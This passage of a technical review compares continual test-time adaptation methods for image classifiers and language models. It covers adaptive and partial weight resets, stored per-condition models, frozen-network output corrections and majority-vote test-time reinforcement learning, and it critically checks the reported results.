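On a single CCC-Hard stream, ASR's resets without its other parts took ROID from 11.8% to 19.4%, and the full method reached 21.4%. The resets therefore account for most of the gain. On the same stream, Lim and colleagues replaced the adaptive timing or depth with fixed values:

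| Version of ASR | Accuracy on CCC-Hard |
|---|---|
| Adaptive timing and depth | 21.4% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 1.1% |
| Reset every 10,000 steps | 15.8% |
| Reset every 20,000 steps | 17.2% |
| Reset every 50,000 steps | 14.3% |
| Always reset the last 20% of layers | 16.8% |
| Always reset the last 50% | 20.8% |
| Always reset the last 80% | 19.7% |
| Always reset all layers | 16.0% |

Always resetting the last half of the layers works almost as well as choosing the depth each time. Adaptive timing matters more, since the best fixed interval scored 4.2 points lower. These figures probably favour ASR somewhat, because they come from the stream that Lim and colleagues used for tuning.

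The failure at 1,000 steps is surprising, because plain ROID with full resets at that interval scored 14.1% on this stream. Some other part of ASR must work badly with frequent resets. Two alternative formulas for μ, which let the threshold fall faster on hard streams, also failed, scoring 0.3% and 4.1%. ASR still works after small changes to its settings, but some reasonable-looking choices make it fail.

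Partial resets also make accuracy steadier. With ETA on CCC-Hard, about 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy in the short run, nearly the same share as for RDumb. But the average drop was 2.5 points, compared with 11.6 for RDumb, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream, ROID's accuracy averaged 41.6% over 20 visits with ASR and 38.0% without resets, so with ASR it kept learning from one visit to the next. Without the recovery penalty, the average with ASR was still 41.0%. However, ASR raised ROID's time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds.

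### Why false alarms did little harm

Lim and colleagues studied false alarms on one order of concatenated ImageNet-C. They checked each proposed reset against a batch with evenly distributed classes, where a healthy model's predictions should not be skewed. Loosening this check let more false alarms through, and ROID's accuracy rose.

One argument is that a batch with skewed predictions produces a biased update whether or not the model is damaged, so interrupting the update helps either way. A simpler explanation is that an unnecessary reset does little harm when it leaves half the layers unchanged and the model relearns quickly.

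Late resets did more harm. On recurring ImageNet-C, Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until the concentration exceeded the threshold by more than 0.01. ROID's average accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, and ETA's fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% it reached without resets. They attribute this to damaged weights entering the long-run average, so waiting may do less harm to a method that doesn't keep such an average.

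These tests used shuffled classes. Mild grouping made little difference to ROID with ASR, which scored 49.1% on concatenated ImageNet-C with grouped classes and 49.5% with shuffled ones. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports a much larger effect from stronger grouping. Starting from a source model with 75% clean accuracy, ROID with ASR had 17.9% error on shuffled CIFAR-10-C and 77.4% on a grouped version. Most of the error on the grouped version probably comes from distorted batch statistics, which resets cannot fix.

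Grouping could also make ASR reset continually. With ten classes, its starting threshold under the ResNet-50 settings is −ln 5, or −1.61. If a batch's averaged logits spread the probability evenly over only four classes, C is −1.39, which is above the threshold even right after a reset. A healthy model that receives only a few classes at a time might therefore be reset too often to adapt.

### Collapse or a real change in the classes?

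Counting how often a model predicts each class cannot show whether a skew comes from the data or from the model's errors. Suppose a model labels 90% of its images "deer" and the rest "horse". If 90% of the images show deer, every prediction could be right. If deer and horses are equally common, the model could be labelling all the deer correctly and 80% of the horses as deer, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

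Looking at the images as well does not fully solve the problem. In heavy fog, the same blurred shape might be a deer or a horse, so two streams could have identical images but different true labels. The model would make the same predictions and updates on both, so any signal computed without labels would have the same value. Yet the model could be right on one stream and wrong on the other. Telling these cases apart requires labels or an outside assumption, such as that all classes stay equally common or that the source model remains reliable. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that skewed predictions alone cannot show whether the model or the data has changed.

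OriTTA, the method of Hwang and colleagues from October 2026, checks its memory of one image per class instead of the incoming mix of classes. The memory starts with synthetic images generated from the source model, and clear test images gradually replace them. At intervals, the current model classifies the memory again, and OriTTA computes

σ = largest number of stored images assigned to one class / number of classes

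A healthy model assigns each stored image to its own class, so σ is 1/K for K classes. OriTTA restores the source weights and the synthetic images when σ exceeds 0.25. A long run of deer images does not raise σ by itself, because the memory still contains images of the other classes.

This test detects only severe imbalance. With 1,000 classes, a model that predicted only five of them, equally often, would have a σ of 0.2 and would not be reset, although it could classify at most 0.5% of a balanced stream correctly. The memory, like others sorted by predicted class, can also store an image of a horse under "deer", and a model that keeps predicting "deer" for that image appears healthy.

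OriTTA never collapsed in the 100 runs on fog where ReCAP collapsed 33 times, and its accuracy averaged 59.0%. OriTTA also uses a different training loss and memory from ReCAP, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reset rule contributed. The rule did not prevent all long-term damage. On the group-normalised ResNet-50, OriTTA averaged 49.6% when the researchers restarted it before each corruption and 40.8% when they did not.

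### Flips, jumps and clocks

Other triggers respond to change over time. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (ABR) uses label flips, which other researchers have linked to lost plasticity. It smooths the flip score and records its lowest value so far. A reset occurs when the slope from that minimum to the current value exceeds β/√n, where n is the time since the minimum and β is 0.000002. Equivalently, the score must rise by more than β√n, so the required rise grows with the time since the minimum.

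ABR then blends the source and adapted weights, giving the source weights a share of L/(L + m), where L is the current flip score and m is its minimum. This share is always more than half, and it is two thirds when the score is double its minimum. ABR reached 43.7% on CCC-Medium and 12.7% on CCC-Hard, compared with 38.9% and 9.6% for RDumb. The evidence for the timing comes only from plotted runs of one method, RPL, in which resetting just after the flip score rose worked better than resetting earlier or later.

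*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses sudden changes in the model's output to decide when to reset. One version tracks the running mean and standard deviation of entropy and resets when the current value is more than 2.5 standard deviations above or below the mean. Another applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current prediction is from a reference distribution, but the paper never defines that reference.

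This small, single-author study used nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images, less than a seventh of the usual length. Entropy-triggered full resets averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for RDumb. Most of the gain came from the streams with the fastest transitions:

| Images at each point of a transition | RDumb | Entropy trigger, full reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.7% | 44.3% |
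| 5,000 | 44.7% | 45.2% |

This kind of trigger detects abrupt change better than slow collapse, because the running mean moves with gradual drift. It may also fire often by chance. If batch entropies were independent and normally distributed, about one batch in 80 would fall outside the limits. ETA needs around 200 steps to reach its peak, so such frequent resets would leave it little time to adapt. The good scores suggest that the trigger fired less often than this, but the paper doesn't report the number of resets.

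*EBaR* (Ma and Qiao, 2025) keeps a counter for each trainable weight and resets the weight when its counter reaches 8,000. The method adapts to a stream of single images. Each image adds 1 to the counter, plus 100 times the weight's relative change if the weight has just been updated. A weight that never changes therefore resets after 8,000 images, while one whose relative change averages 0.01 per image resets after 4,000. The rule treats large changes as a sign of accumulating damage, but the weight could also be learning something useful.

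On one pass through ImageNet-C, the clock alone raised ETA's accuracy from 39.6% to 42.7%. Adding a partial reset, which should retain more of the slowly changing weights, raised it to 44.3%. But in the printed formula, the adapted value's share of each weight after a reset is (1 − α)T/8,000, where T is the number of images since the last reset and α is 0.99. Since T cannot exceed 8,000, that share is at most 1%. This is almost a full reset and could hardly explain a gain of 1.6 points, so the formula or the value of α is probably a misprint.

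### Do partial resets beat full ones?

In the ASR experiments, resetting the last half of the layers scored 4.8 points higher on CCC-Hard than resetting all of them. *RDumb++* reports the opposite on CCC-Medium, where full resets after an entropy trigger averaged 44.2% and partial ones 41.7%. But another table in the paper gives 44.3% for partial resets, apparently also on CCC-Medium. If that figure is right, full and partial resets performed about equally well there.

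The two studies also mean different things by a partial reset. ASR returns some layers completely to their source values. Mishra moves every weight part of the way back to its source value, usually half, so half of every error remains. If the weights drift by a distance D in the same direction between resets, then after many half-resets the leftover distance r satisfies r = (r + D)/2, which gives r = D. The model then starts each cycle at a distance D from the source and ends it at 2D. With full resets, it would start at 0 and end at D.

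ASR can leave early layers unrestored for a long time, but this is less risky with ROID, which already pulls all the trained weights slightly toward the source at every step. The best current evidence favours resetting the later layers over resetting everything, at least for ROID on CCC. This evidence does not show that blending all the weights with the source weights works equally well. ABR also blends them, but its paper does not compare this with a full reset.

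### Do resets hurt vision transformers?

Two 2026 studies disagree about resets for a vision transformer on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues found that ASR nearly doubled ROID's accuracy. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* found that every reset method did worse than plain ROID, with 84.0% error for ROID with ASR and 76.0% without resets. In accuracy, with the spread across nine streams, the results are:

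| Method | Lim and colleagues' full-length streams | The other study's shorter streams |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 14.8% ± 0.6 | 13.4% ± 5.8 |
| ROID | 14.3% ± 8.2 | 24.0% ± 10.8 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 25.7% ± 1.4 | 23.5% ± 10.6 |
| ROID with ASR | 28.1% ± 0.6 | 16.0% ± 16.3 |

Stream length can explain why plain ROID did so much better in the second study. That study's 50,000-image streams last only 782 steps, too few for a slow collapse to show.

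Yet the stated length cannot be right for all the runs. RDumb's first reset comes after 1,000 steps, so it would never happen on a 782-step stream, and ROID would score the same with and without fixed resets. But the scores differ at every level of CCC. The paper also plots one CCC-Hard stream with 3,128 batches, which would be about 200,000 images. Either some streams were longer than stated or the settings differed from the description.

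The two studies report similar results for fixed resets, 25.7% and 23.5%, but conflict on ASR. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* attributes ASR's loss to returning a transformer to a poor source model. But fixed resets return all the trained weights to that model and lose only half a point, so something specific to ASR must account for most of its loss.

The settings are one possible explanation. For transformers, Lim and colleagues started the threshold at +0.69, above the highest possible concentration, and let it fall very slowly. Even in the fastest possible case, it would reach only −3.4 after 782 steps, so a reset would require predictions about as concentrated as an even spread over 31 classes. The other study lists separate ASR settings for each difficulty level, whereas Lim and colleagues used one set per network for all levels, so the two studies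 may not have tested the same rule.

The study found that ASR's resets were involved in the loss. When the researchers blocked resets whenever the source model's reliability score was below 0.40, the error of their own method, RMemSafe, fell from 83.2% to 76.4%, about the same as plain ROID's. This test can't separate the effect of the resets from that of ASR's recovery penalty, because the penalty has no effect until the first reset. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Error ranged from about 58% to 100% across the nine streams, and the difference between RMemSafe with ASR and plain ROID had a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

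On the full streams, resets clearly help the standard vision transformer. ETA, which collapsed without them, reached 24.5% accuracy with ASR, slightly more than with fixed resets. With the much smaller ViT-Tiny, however, ROID scored 0.1% on CCC-Hard with or without resets. To test whether the conflict comes from stream length or from the reset rule, one could run ROID with ASR's published transformer settings on the full streams and record its accuracy after 782, 3,128 and 117,000 steps.

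## Can stored adaptations or frozen weights avoid the problem?

A reset removes accumulated errors but also discards useful learning. One way to avoid this trade-off is to store a separately adapted set of weights for each condition, so that the weights adapted to fog are available when fog returns. Another is to leave the source weights unchanged and correct only the network's features or predictions.

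### A separate model for each condition

Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, store several adapted versions of a model and choose between them by the style of the incoming images. Their method runs on top of an existing one, such as EATA. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It passes the images through the early layers of VGG-19, an older ImageNet classifier with fixed weights, and takes the logarithm of each channel's variance. The resulting list of d numbers, s, describes texture and contrast more than objects.
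2. It compares s with the stored centre of each known style. If s is too far from every centre, it starts a new style.
3. A new style gets its own model, copied from the stored model whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied.
4. It updates only the model for the nearest style.
5. To make predictions, it averages the weights of all the stored models. The share of model k is proportional to exp(−‖s − cₖ‖/√d), where cₖ is the centre of its style.

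The clustering doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so a damaged model cannot misroute later batches. But a new model starts as a copy of an adapted one and can inherit its damage.

The method stores only the trainable weights of each version. For a ResNet-50, 16 copies of the scales and shifts take about 3.4 MB, not counting the VGG layers. With EATA, the running time rises by about 30%. Vray and colleagues cap the number of models. On CIFAR-100-C, the error levelled off once the cap reached 16, about one model per corruption.

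### What the theory bounds

The theoretical argument for ReservoirTTA concerns random drift. If each step has learning rate η and gradient variance V, the variance of the weights after t steps is about tη²V. Let θ* be the best weights for the current condition and β the distance from θ* beyond which adaptation collapses. Then

Pr(‖θₜ − θ*‖ > β) ≤ Var(θₜ) / (β − ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)²

Suppose η²V is 1 and the source weights lie 20 units inside the safe region. The bound is 25% after 100 steps and reaches 100% after 400, at which point it is uninformative. Mixing in 1% of the source weights at every step, as ROID does, keeps the variance below 49.3 and the bound below 12.4% for a stream of any length.

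This theorem assumes that the average weights approach θ*. Error accumulation breaks that assumption, because wrong pseudo-labels can push the average away from θ*. The theorem also covers only one model in one condition. Vray and colleagues use it to argue for separate models, since weights that are safe for fog may lie outside the safe region for noise.

### Results on recurring streams

In their own tests, Vray and colleagues ran 20 visits to each benchmark. The table gives the error on the first visit, then on the twentieth:

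| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| Tent | 19.3 → 87.8% | 61.4 → 99.0% | 62.6 → 99.5% |
| Tent with ReservoirTTA | 18.3 → 17.6% | 38.1 → 44.0% | 62.6 → 58.2% |
| ETA | 17.8 → 30.9% | 32.0 → 37.6% | 60.0 → 59.4% |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 17.5 → 16.4% | 31.6 → 30.0% | 59.8 → 53.1% |
| EATA | 17.5 → 17.8% | 30.5 → 30.5% | 57.5 → 55.9% |
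| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 17.5 → 16.4% | 30.6 → 28.4% | 58.0 → 51.0% |
| RDumb | 17.8 → 18.4% | 32.0 → 32.9% | 59.8 → 56.8% |

ReservoirTTA improved every method by the last visit, and the gains were similar when conditions returned in an irregular order. The benefit seems to come mainly from keeping what the model has learned. In another experiment, error on the twentieth visit to CIFAR-100-C was 32.2% with resets at fixed intervals, 31.2% with resets when conditions changed, and 28.4% with stored models.

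However, twenty visits are a milder test for ReservoirTTA than for a single model. If each of the 15 corruptions has its own model, that model trains on only 20 blocks of images in the whole run, whereas a single model trains on 300. Each stored model would need 300 visits to receive as many updates, so these results don't show whether ReservoirTTA prevents deterioration or only delays it. Tent's rising error on CIFAR-100-C suggests that at least some of the effect is delay.

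### The independent test

Lim and colleagues added ReservoirTTA to three methods on the full CCC streams. Each cell gives the accuracy without it, then with it:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 → 48.9% | 19.0 → 42.0% | 0.3 → 1.2% |
| EATA | 49.5 → 51.5% | 39.2 → 42.0% | 0.8 → 7.6% |
| ROID | 49.9 → 50.9% | 40.5 → 40.9% | 12.5 → 13.7% |

On CCC-Medium, ETA did better with stored models than with resets every 1,000 steps, which gave 39.4%. The published ETA and EATA scores at this level are identical to two decimal places, including the spread, so one may be a copying error. On CCC-Hard, ETA with stored models stayed slightly below the source model's 1.3%, whereas resets raised it to 9.8%. Resets also did better than stored models for EATA and ROID on CCC-Hard.

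A likely reason is that ReservoirTTA separates conditions but does not repair a damaged model. If 16 models shared a CCC stream equally, each would still take about 7,300 steps, more than seven times RDumb's reset interval. ETA can collapse well within that time on severe corruption. Resetting each stored model separately would be a natural remedy, but it would erase some of the learning the method is meant to keep.

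The gains on recurring streams did not fully carry over to the recurring ImageNet-C stream of Lim and colleagues either. ROID averaged 38.0% accuracy alone and 36.8% with ReservoirTTA. The stored models started at 31.5%, almost four points behind ROID alone at that stage, and reached 37.1% by the last visit. Three of the stream's four corruptions are kinds of noise, so a single model can apply what it learns from one to the others, which separate models can do much less.

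ReservoirTTA therefore suits streams with a few distinct conditions that return often, such as day, night, rain and fog for a fixed outdoor camera. It helps less when each condition appears only once, or when the base method collapses before a condition returns.

### Stored prompts

DPCore, another 2025 method, keeps a pool of *prompts*, which are small learned inputs added to a vision transformer whose own weights stay fixed. In a comparison by Vray and colleagues, DPCore had more trainable parameters and ran more slowly than ReservoirTTA with the same kind of prompts. DPCore's trainable parameters amounted to 1.05% of the model, and it took 3.8 times as long as the unadapted network. The figures for ReservoirTTA were 0.11% and 3.0 times.

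DPCore freezes the network and stores prompts, but it also got worse with repetition. Over 20 visits to ImageNet-C, its error rose from 40.2% to 46.0%, close to the source model's 48.8%, while ReservoirTTA with prompts improved from 38.0% to 33.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, found a similar loss with a different source model. DPCore's accuracy fell from 60.1% on the first pass to 54.7% on the second, then stayed near 55.5% for eight more passes. This sudden drop and plateau looks more like interference between stored prompts than steadily growing error.

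### Adjusting only the outputs

A frozen teacher keeps the training targets from drifting, but the student can still drift. LAME leaves all the network's weights unchanged. It adjusts the predictions for a batch together, keeping each close to the network's original output while encouraging images with similar features to share a label.

Suppose the network gives an image a 45% chance of being a horse and a 55% chance of being a deer, and most similar images in the batch look like horses. If their combined influence multiplies the odds of "horse" by e (about 2.72), the probability of "horse" rises to 69%. The adjustment applies only to this batch, so no error can pass to the next one.

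Hoang and colleagues tested LAME on recurring streams that group images by class. On CIFAR-10-C, its error was 31.1%, against 43.5% without adaptation, and stayed the same across all 20 visits. On ImageNet-C it barely helped, with 80.9% error against 82.0%. A batch from a grouped ten-class stream contains many images of the same class, so an image's neighbours help to identify its class. With 1,000 classes, an image has fewer neighbours of its own class, and the source model labels most of them wrongly.

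LAME can also reduce accuracy. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAME reached 54.2% on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, compared with 55.6% for the unadapted model. On low-contrast images it lost almost eight points. LAME does not learn across batches, a tradeoff that is worthwhile mainly when there are few classes, samples of the same class arrive together, and the source model is already fairly accurate.

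### Re-centring the features

NEO, the method of Murphy and colleagues, corrects the feature vectors just before the final layer. Corruption shifts many of these vectors in a common direction, so NEO keeps their running mean and subtracts it. If h is a feature vector and μ the running mean, the final layer receives h − μ. After batch i, the new mean is

μᵢ = ((i − 1)/i) μᵢ₋₁ + (1/i) × (average feature vector of batch i)

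Subtracting the whole mean is right only if clean feature vectors average to zero. Theory predicts that they do in a network trained long enough on equally common classes, and the measurements roughly agree. With heavy Gaussian noise, the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of a clean image and its noisy copy averaged −0.44. Subtracting the mean raised it to 0.49, almost the 0.51 obtained by subtracting the true average shift, which requires clean images to compute.

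With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% without measurable extra time or memory. Accuracy rose most on low-contrast images, from 32.6% to 58.2%.

The running mean stores history, but it isn't computed from predictions, so a wrong label cannot lead to further wrong labels. It can still become outdated. If 1,000 foggy images follow 99,000 clear ones, the foggy images make up only 1% of the mean. Murphy and colleagues therefore offer a continual version with a moving average. If each batch replaced 5% of the mean, for example, the old mean's weight would halve in about 14 batches.

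A long run of one class can also bias the mean, as it does batch statistics. Murphy and colleagues found that a mean estimated from a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 by more than three points. This shows that classes largely share the shift, but the result excludes the class used to estimate the mean, which is the most likely to lose accuracy.

### Corrections that must show a gain

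The method in *Not Every Correction Helps* (September 2026), called GAIN, also freezes the network but keeps more history. For each class it stores an average feature vector, or centre, which starts at the final layer's weights for that class. It processes each image as follows:

1. The frozen network gives its class probabilities, s.
2. GAIN proposes a second set, q, based on the distance from the image's feature vector to each centre.
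3. It computes a third set, r, from the same centres but allows for uncertainty in those based on few images.
4. It combines the first two in the form p(c) ∝ s(c)^(1−λ) q(c)^λ and chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that brings p closest to r.
5. After the whole batch, it updates the centres using p. Each image counts in proportion to the probability that the frozen network gave to the final label.

Suppose there are two classes, and s gives "horse" a probability of 40% while q gives it 90%. If r gives it 80%, GAIN sets λ to 0.69 and outputs 80%. If r gives it 30%, GAIN discards the correction and outputs the original 40%.

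Unlike NEO's mean, these centres depend on predictions, so mistakes can corrupt them. If GAIN labels a horse "deer", the deer centre moves toward horses. Weighting by the frozen network's support reduces the damage. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 61.9% to 59.9% and raised calibration error from 6.0% to 11.9%. But the weighting cannot filter out mistakes that the source model makes confidently.

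The check in step 4 also weakens with time. The allowance for uncertainty shrinks as images accumulate, so r approaches q and λ approaches 1, even if the centres are precise but wrong. The original centre has the weight of only three images, and old images never lose weight, so a new condition late in a long stream would move the centres slowly. GAIN also lowers the prior probability of classes that it has predicted often. This helps when classes are equally common but could reduce accuracy when most of a camera's images show cars.

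None of this appeared in the longest test, which ran through ImageNet-C ten times without a reset. GAIN's accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.5%, and NEO's stayed at 56.1%. The accuracy of AEA, a method that updates weights, rose to 59.5% before collapsing to 0.1%. But the test covered only 750,000 images, and TRIBE collapsed soon after processing that many.

Freezing the network limits what a method can learn, since it cannot recover details that the early layers no longer extract. In the single-pass comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the cost depended on the corruption:

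| Accuracy with a vision transformer | Fog | Low contrast | Glass blur | Zoom blur | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 8.6% | 21.2% | 36.7% | 44.2% |
| GAIN (frozen weights) | 72.6% | 61.9% | 44.1% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| REM (updated weights) | 64.6% | 53.2% | 51.0% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

GAIN did better than REM on fog and low contrast, where NEO's results also suggest that much of the damage is a common shift. It did worse on these two kinds of blur, where changing how the network extracts features seems to matter more. GAIN also ran almost five times as fast and used 0.8 GB of memory, compared with 26.8 GB for REM. This makes it attractive for small devices and for streams dominated by haze or poor contrast.

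## Does the same failure occur outside image classification?

In tests on driving images, models that label every pixel or locate objects also collapsed. Text differs more from image classification, because text models rarely use batch normalisation and a change of language or topic has little in common with a visual change such as fog.

### Question answering across changing domains

In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) adapted a question-answering model over a series of tasks. The source model was XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a multilingual transformer trained on questions about short English passages. At test time it received questions with typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, questions from two other reading tests, and questions in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The tasks came in short streams of seven and long streams of eleven, each in three orders.

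The score is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. These are averages over the three orders, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Short streams | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| Tent | 32.3% | 21.3% |
| OIL (teacher and student) | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| CoTTA | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| SoTTA (class-balanced memory) | 43.2% | 38.6% |
| REM | 42.9% | 38.3% |
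| SAR | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| CTTA-T | 54.0% | 57.7% |

All six existing methods scored below the source model on both kinds of stream, and each had a larger gap on the long one. CoTTA's gap grew from 3.5 points to almost 27. The order of the tasks also affected scores. With a more robustly trained source model, Tent scored 55.9% on one order of the eleven tasks and 23.1% on another.

Poor settings may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and otherwise kept the defaults, most of which came from work on images. But in their own method, they set a threshold separately for each source model. They also found that training only on confident predictions worked worse than training on all predictions, and they attribute this to confident mistakes after a change of domain.

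CTTA-T combines an averaged teacher with random restoration, but unlike CoTTA it restores the teacher's weights instead of the student's. Its exact match averaged 55.9% with restoration but 47.6% without it, well below the source model's 54.2%. With restoration in place, the other parts mattered much less. Replacing the adaptive averaging factor with a fixed one lowered the average by only 0.5 points.

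Liu and colleagues also tested Anti-CF, which anchors the adapting model to the source model's outputs but needs source data to prepare an added network. It averaged 1.2 points below CTTA-T, and with the more robust source model it did worse than no adaptation. Anchoring prevented the large losses in these tests, but even CTTA-T gained less than two points over no adaptation.

Damage built up more slowly when a model classified a stream of reviews by sentiment. CoTTA matched the source model's 87.6% accuracy on the first task. On the sixth, which was in Japanese, it scored 34.6%, compared with 44.1% for the source model.

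### Majority votes as pseudo-labels

*Test-time reinforcement learning* trains a language model on problems without known answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method, TTRL:

1. The model writes many responses to a problem, often 64.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
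4. An update makes the rewarded responses more likely.

This works well when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose instead that a wrong answer has 40% of the samples, the right answer 35% and a third answer 25%. If each answer has its own logit and the wrong answer wins the vote, the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p) for the winner, where p is its probability. For any other answer with probability q, it is −pq. The wrong answer's logit therefore rises by 0.24 times the step size, while the right answer's falls by 0.14 and the third answer's by 0.10. With a deliberately large step size of 1, the shares change as follows:

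| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 58.3% | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Right answer | 35.0% | 29.3% | 23.5% | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Third answer | 25.0% | 21.8% | 18.2% | 14.7% | 9.5% |

The outcome depends partly on luck at the start. With 64 samples, the right answer would win the first vote roughly 30% of the time. After one step toward the wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning the next vote drops to about 3%.

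A common training algorithm, GRPO, gives weak majorities extra influence, as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out. It rescales the rewards within each group of responses. If a share f of the responses earns the reward, each of them gets a weight of

√((1 − f) / f)

This is 1.22 for a 40% majority but only 0.33 for a 90% majority.

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, accepts a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example the lead is five points, so SCRL would not reward the wrong answer. It would still reward a wrong answer that had 60% of the samples. SCRL also penalises rare answers that the model produced with above-average uncertainty.

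With 32 responses per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% accuracy over five benchmarks when trained with SCRL, up from 41.6% with TTRL. Most of that gain came from Minerva, the one benchmark on which TTRL's accuracy fell sharply during training. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the average gain was 1.6 points.

### More samples cannot correct a wrong majority

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer, or it may favour the right one and lose the vote by chance. For a problem with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a response is right. The chance that a vote among m responses disagrees with the model's true preference is at most

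exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is 0.7, a vote among 32 responses is wrong at most 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 64 at most 0.6%. If ρ is 0.3, the 32-response vote is wrong at least 92.3% of the time, and the 64-response vote at least 99.4%. Extra samples therefore reduce chance errors, but when the model favors a wrong answer, they make that answer more likely to win the vote.

Liao and colleagues report that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. With 16 responses per problem, the majority answer was wrong on about 35% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 51% of the harder AMC contest problems and 81% of the still harder AIME 2024 problems.

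Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its responses rose toward 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was much larger on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, where TTRL cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

They compared four methods on five models and six benchmarks. Counting the results in their main table gives the following totals out of 30 runs per method:

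| Method | What it rewards | Training collapsed | Finished below the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | Confidence | 11 | 12 |
| TTRL | Agreement with the majority | 3 | 4 |
| Co-Reward | Agreement across versions of a problem | 3 | 5 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Agreement, with weaker updates after close votes | 2 | 1 |

RENT, the method most similar to Tent, failed most often. Its reward may not be the only cause, because it used eight responses per problem and the other methods used 32.

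PC-Dr.DPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, includes a cache meant to prevent forgetting. The first time all responses to a problem agree, the cache stores them. If a later vote favours a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the cache raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. Without it, pseudo-label accuracy gradually declined. But unanimous responses can be wrong, in which case the model trains on the wrong answer even when a later vote favours the right one.

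### Correct answers that disappear

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks each problem through training. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. The "extinction window" is the early period in which the right answer can still win.

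The researchers propose the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign. It rises while answers compete and falls when one becomes dominant, before accuracy visibly drops. In the Llama run, the right answer made up 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the rate collapsed. However, the flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer, so a low value could mean either success or failure.

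Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing. During that period it also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which would include the right answer in the 40% against 35% example. Once a contested problem has settled, it skips some updates. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% on the Llama model, and from 57.6% to 59.7% on the stronger Qwen3-4B.

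Lin and colleagues also report that TTRL made the Llama model worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and taught it to solve only 0.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in the model's overall accuracy from 43.9% to 52.1%. Accuracy on the problems it got worse at fell by an average of 63 points, which alone should lower overall accuracy by 34 points. One possible explanation is that they measured overall accuracy earlier in training.

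Wang and colleagues found much less damage with PC-Dr.DPO on the same model and benchmark. The adapted model still solved about 90% of the problems that the first majority vote had got right. Both studies support the claim that gains in average accuracy can hide losses, but the size of those losses remains uncertain.

Baselines differ between papers here too. Lin and colleagues report 52.1% for plain TTRL with this model on MATH-500, while Liao and colleagues report 61.6%, although both start from 43.9%. TTRL-Guard's 57.3% is between the two.

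### Checking answers with tools

A language model's answer can sometimes be checked without knowing the correct one. In T³RL, Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model writes a short Python program to recompute the answer to each problem. A response whose answer matches the program's output counts as several votes; five worked best for one of the models. Suppose 40 of 100 responses give the same wrong answer and 35 give the right one. If each verified response counts as five votes, the right answer wins when the check passes at least two more right responses than wrong ones.

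T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The check changed the majority answer on 5.4% of AIME problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems. T³RL also beat TTRL without a second model. When Qwen3-4B checked its own answers with code, it scored 39.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.4% for TTRL and 40.0% with an outside verifier.

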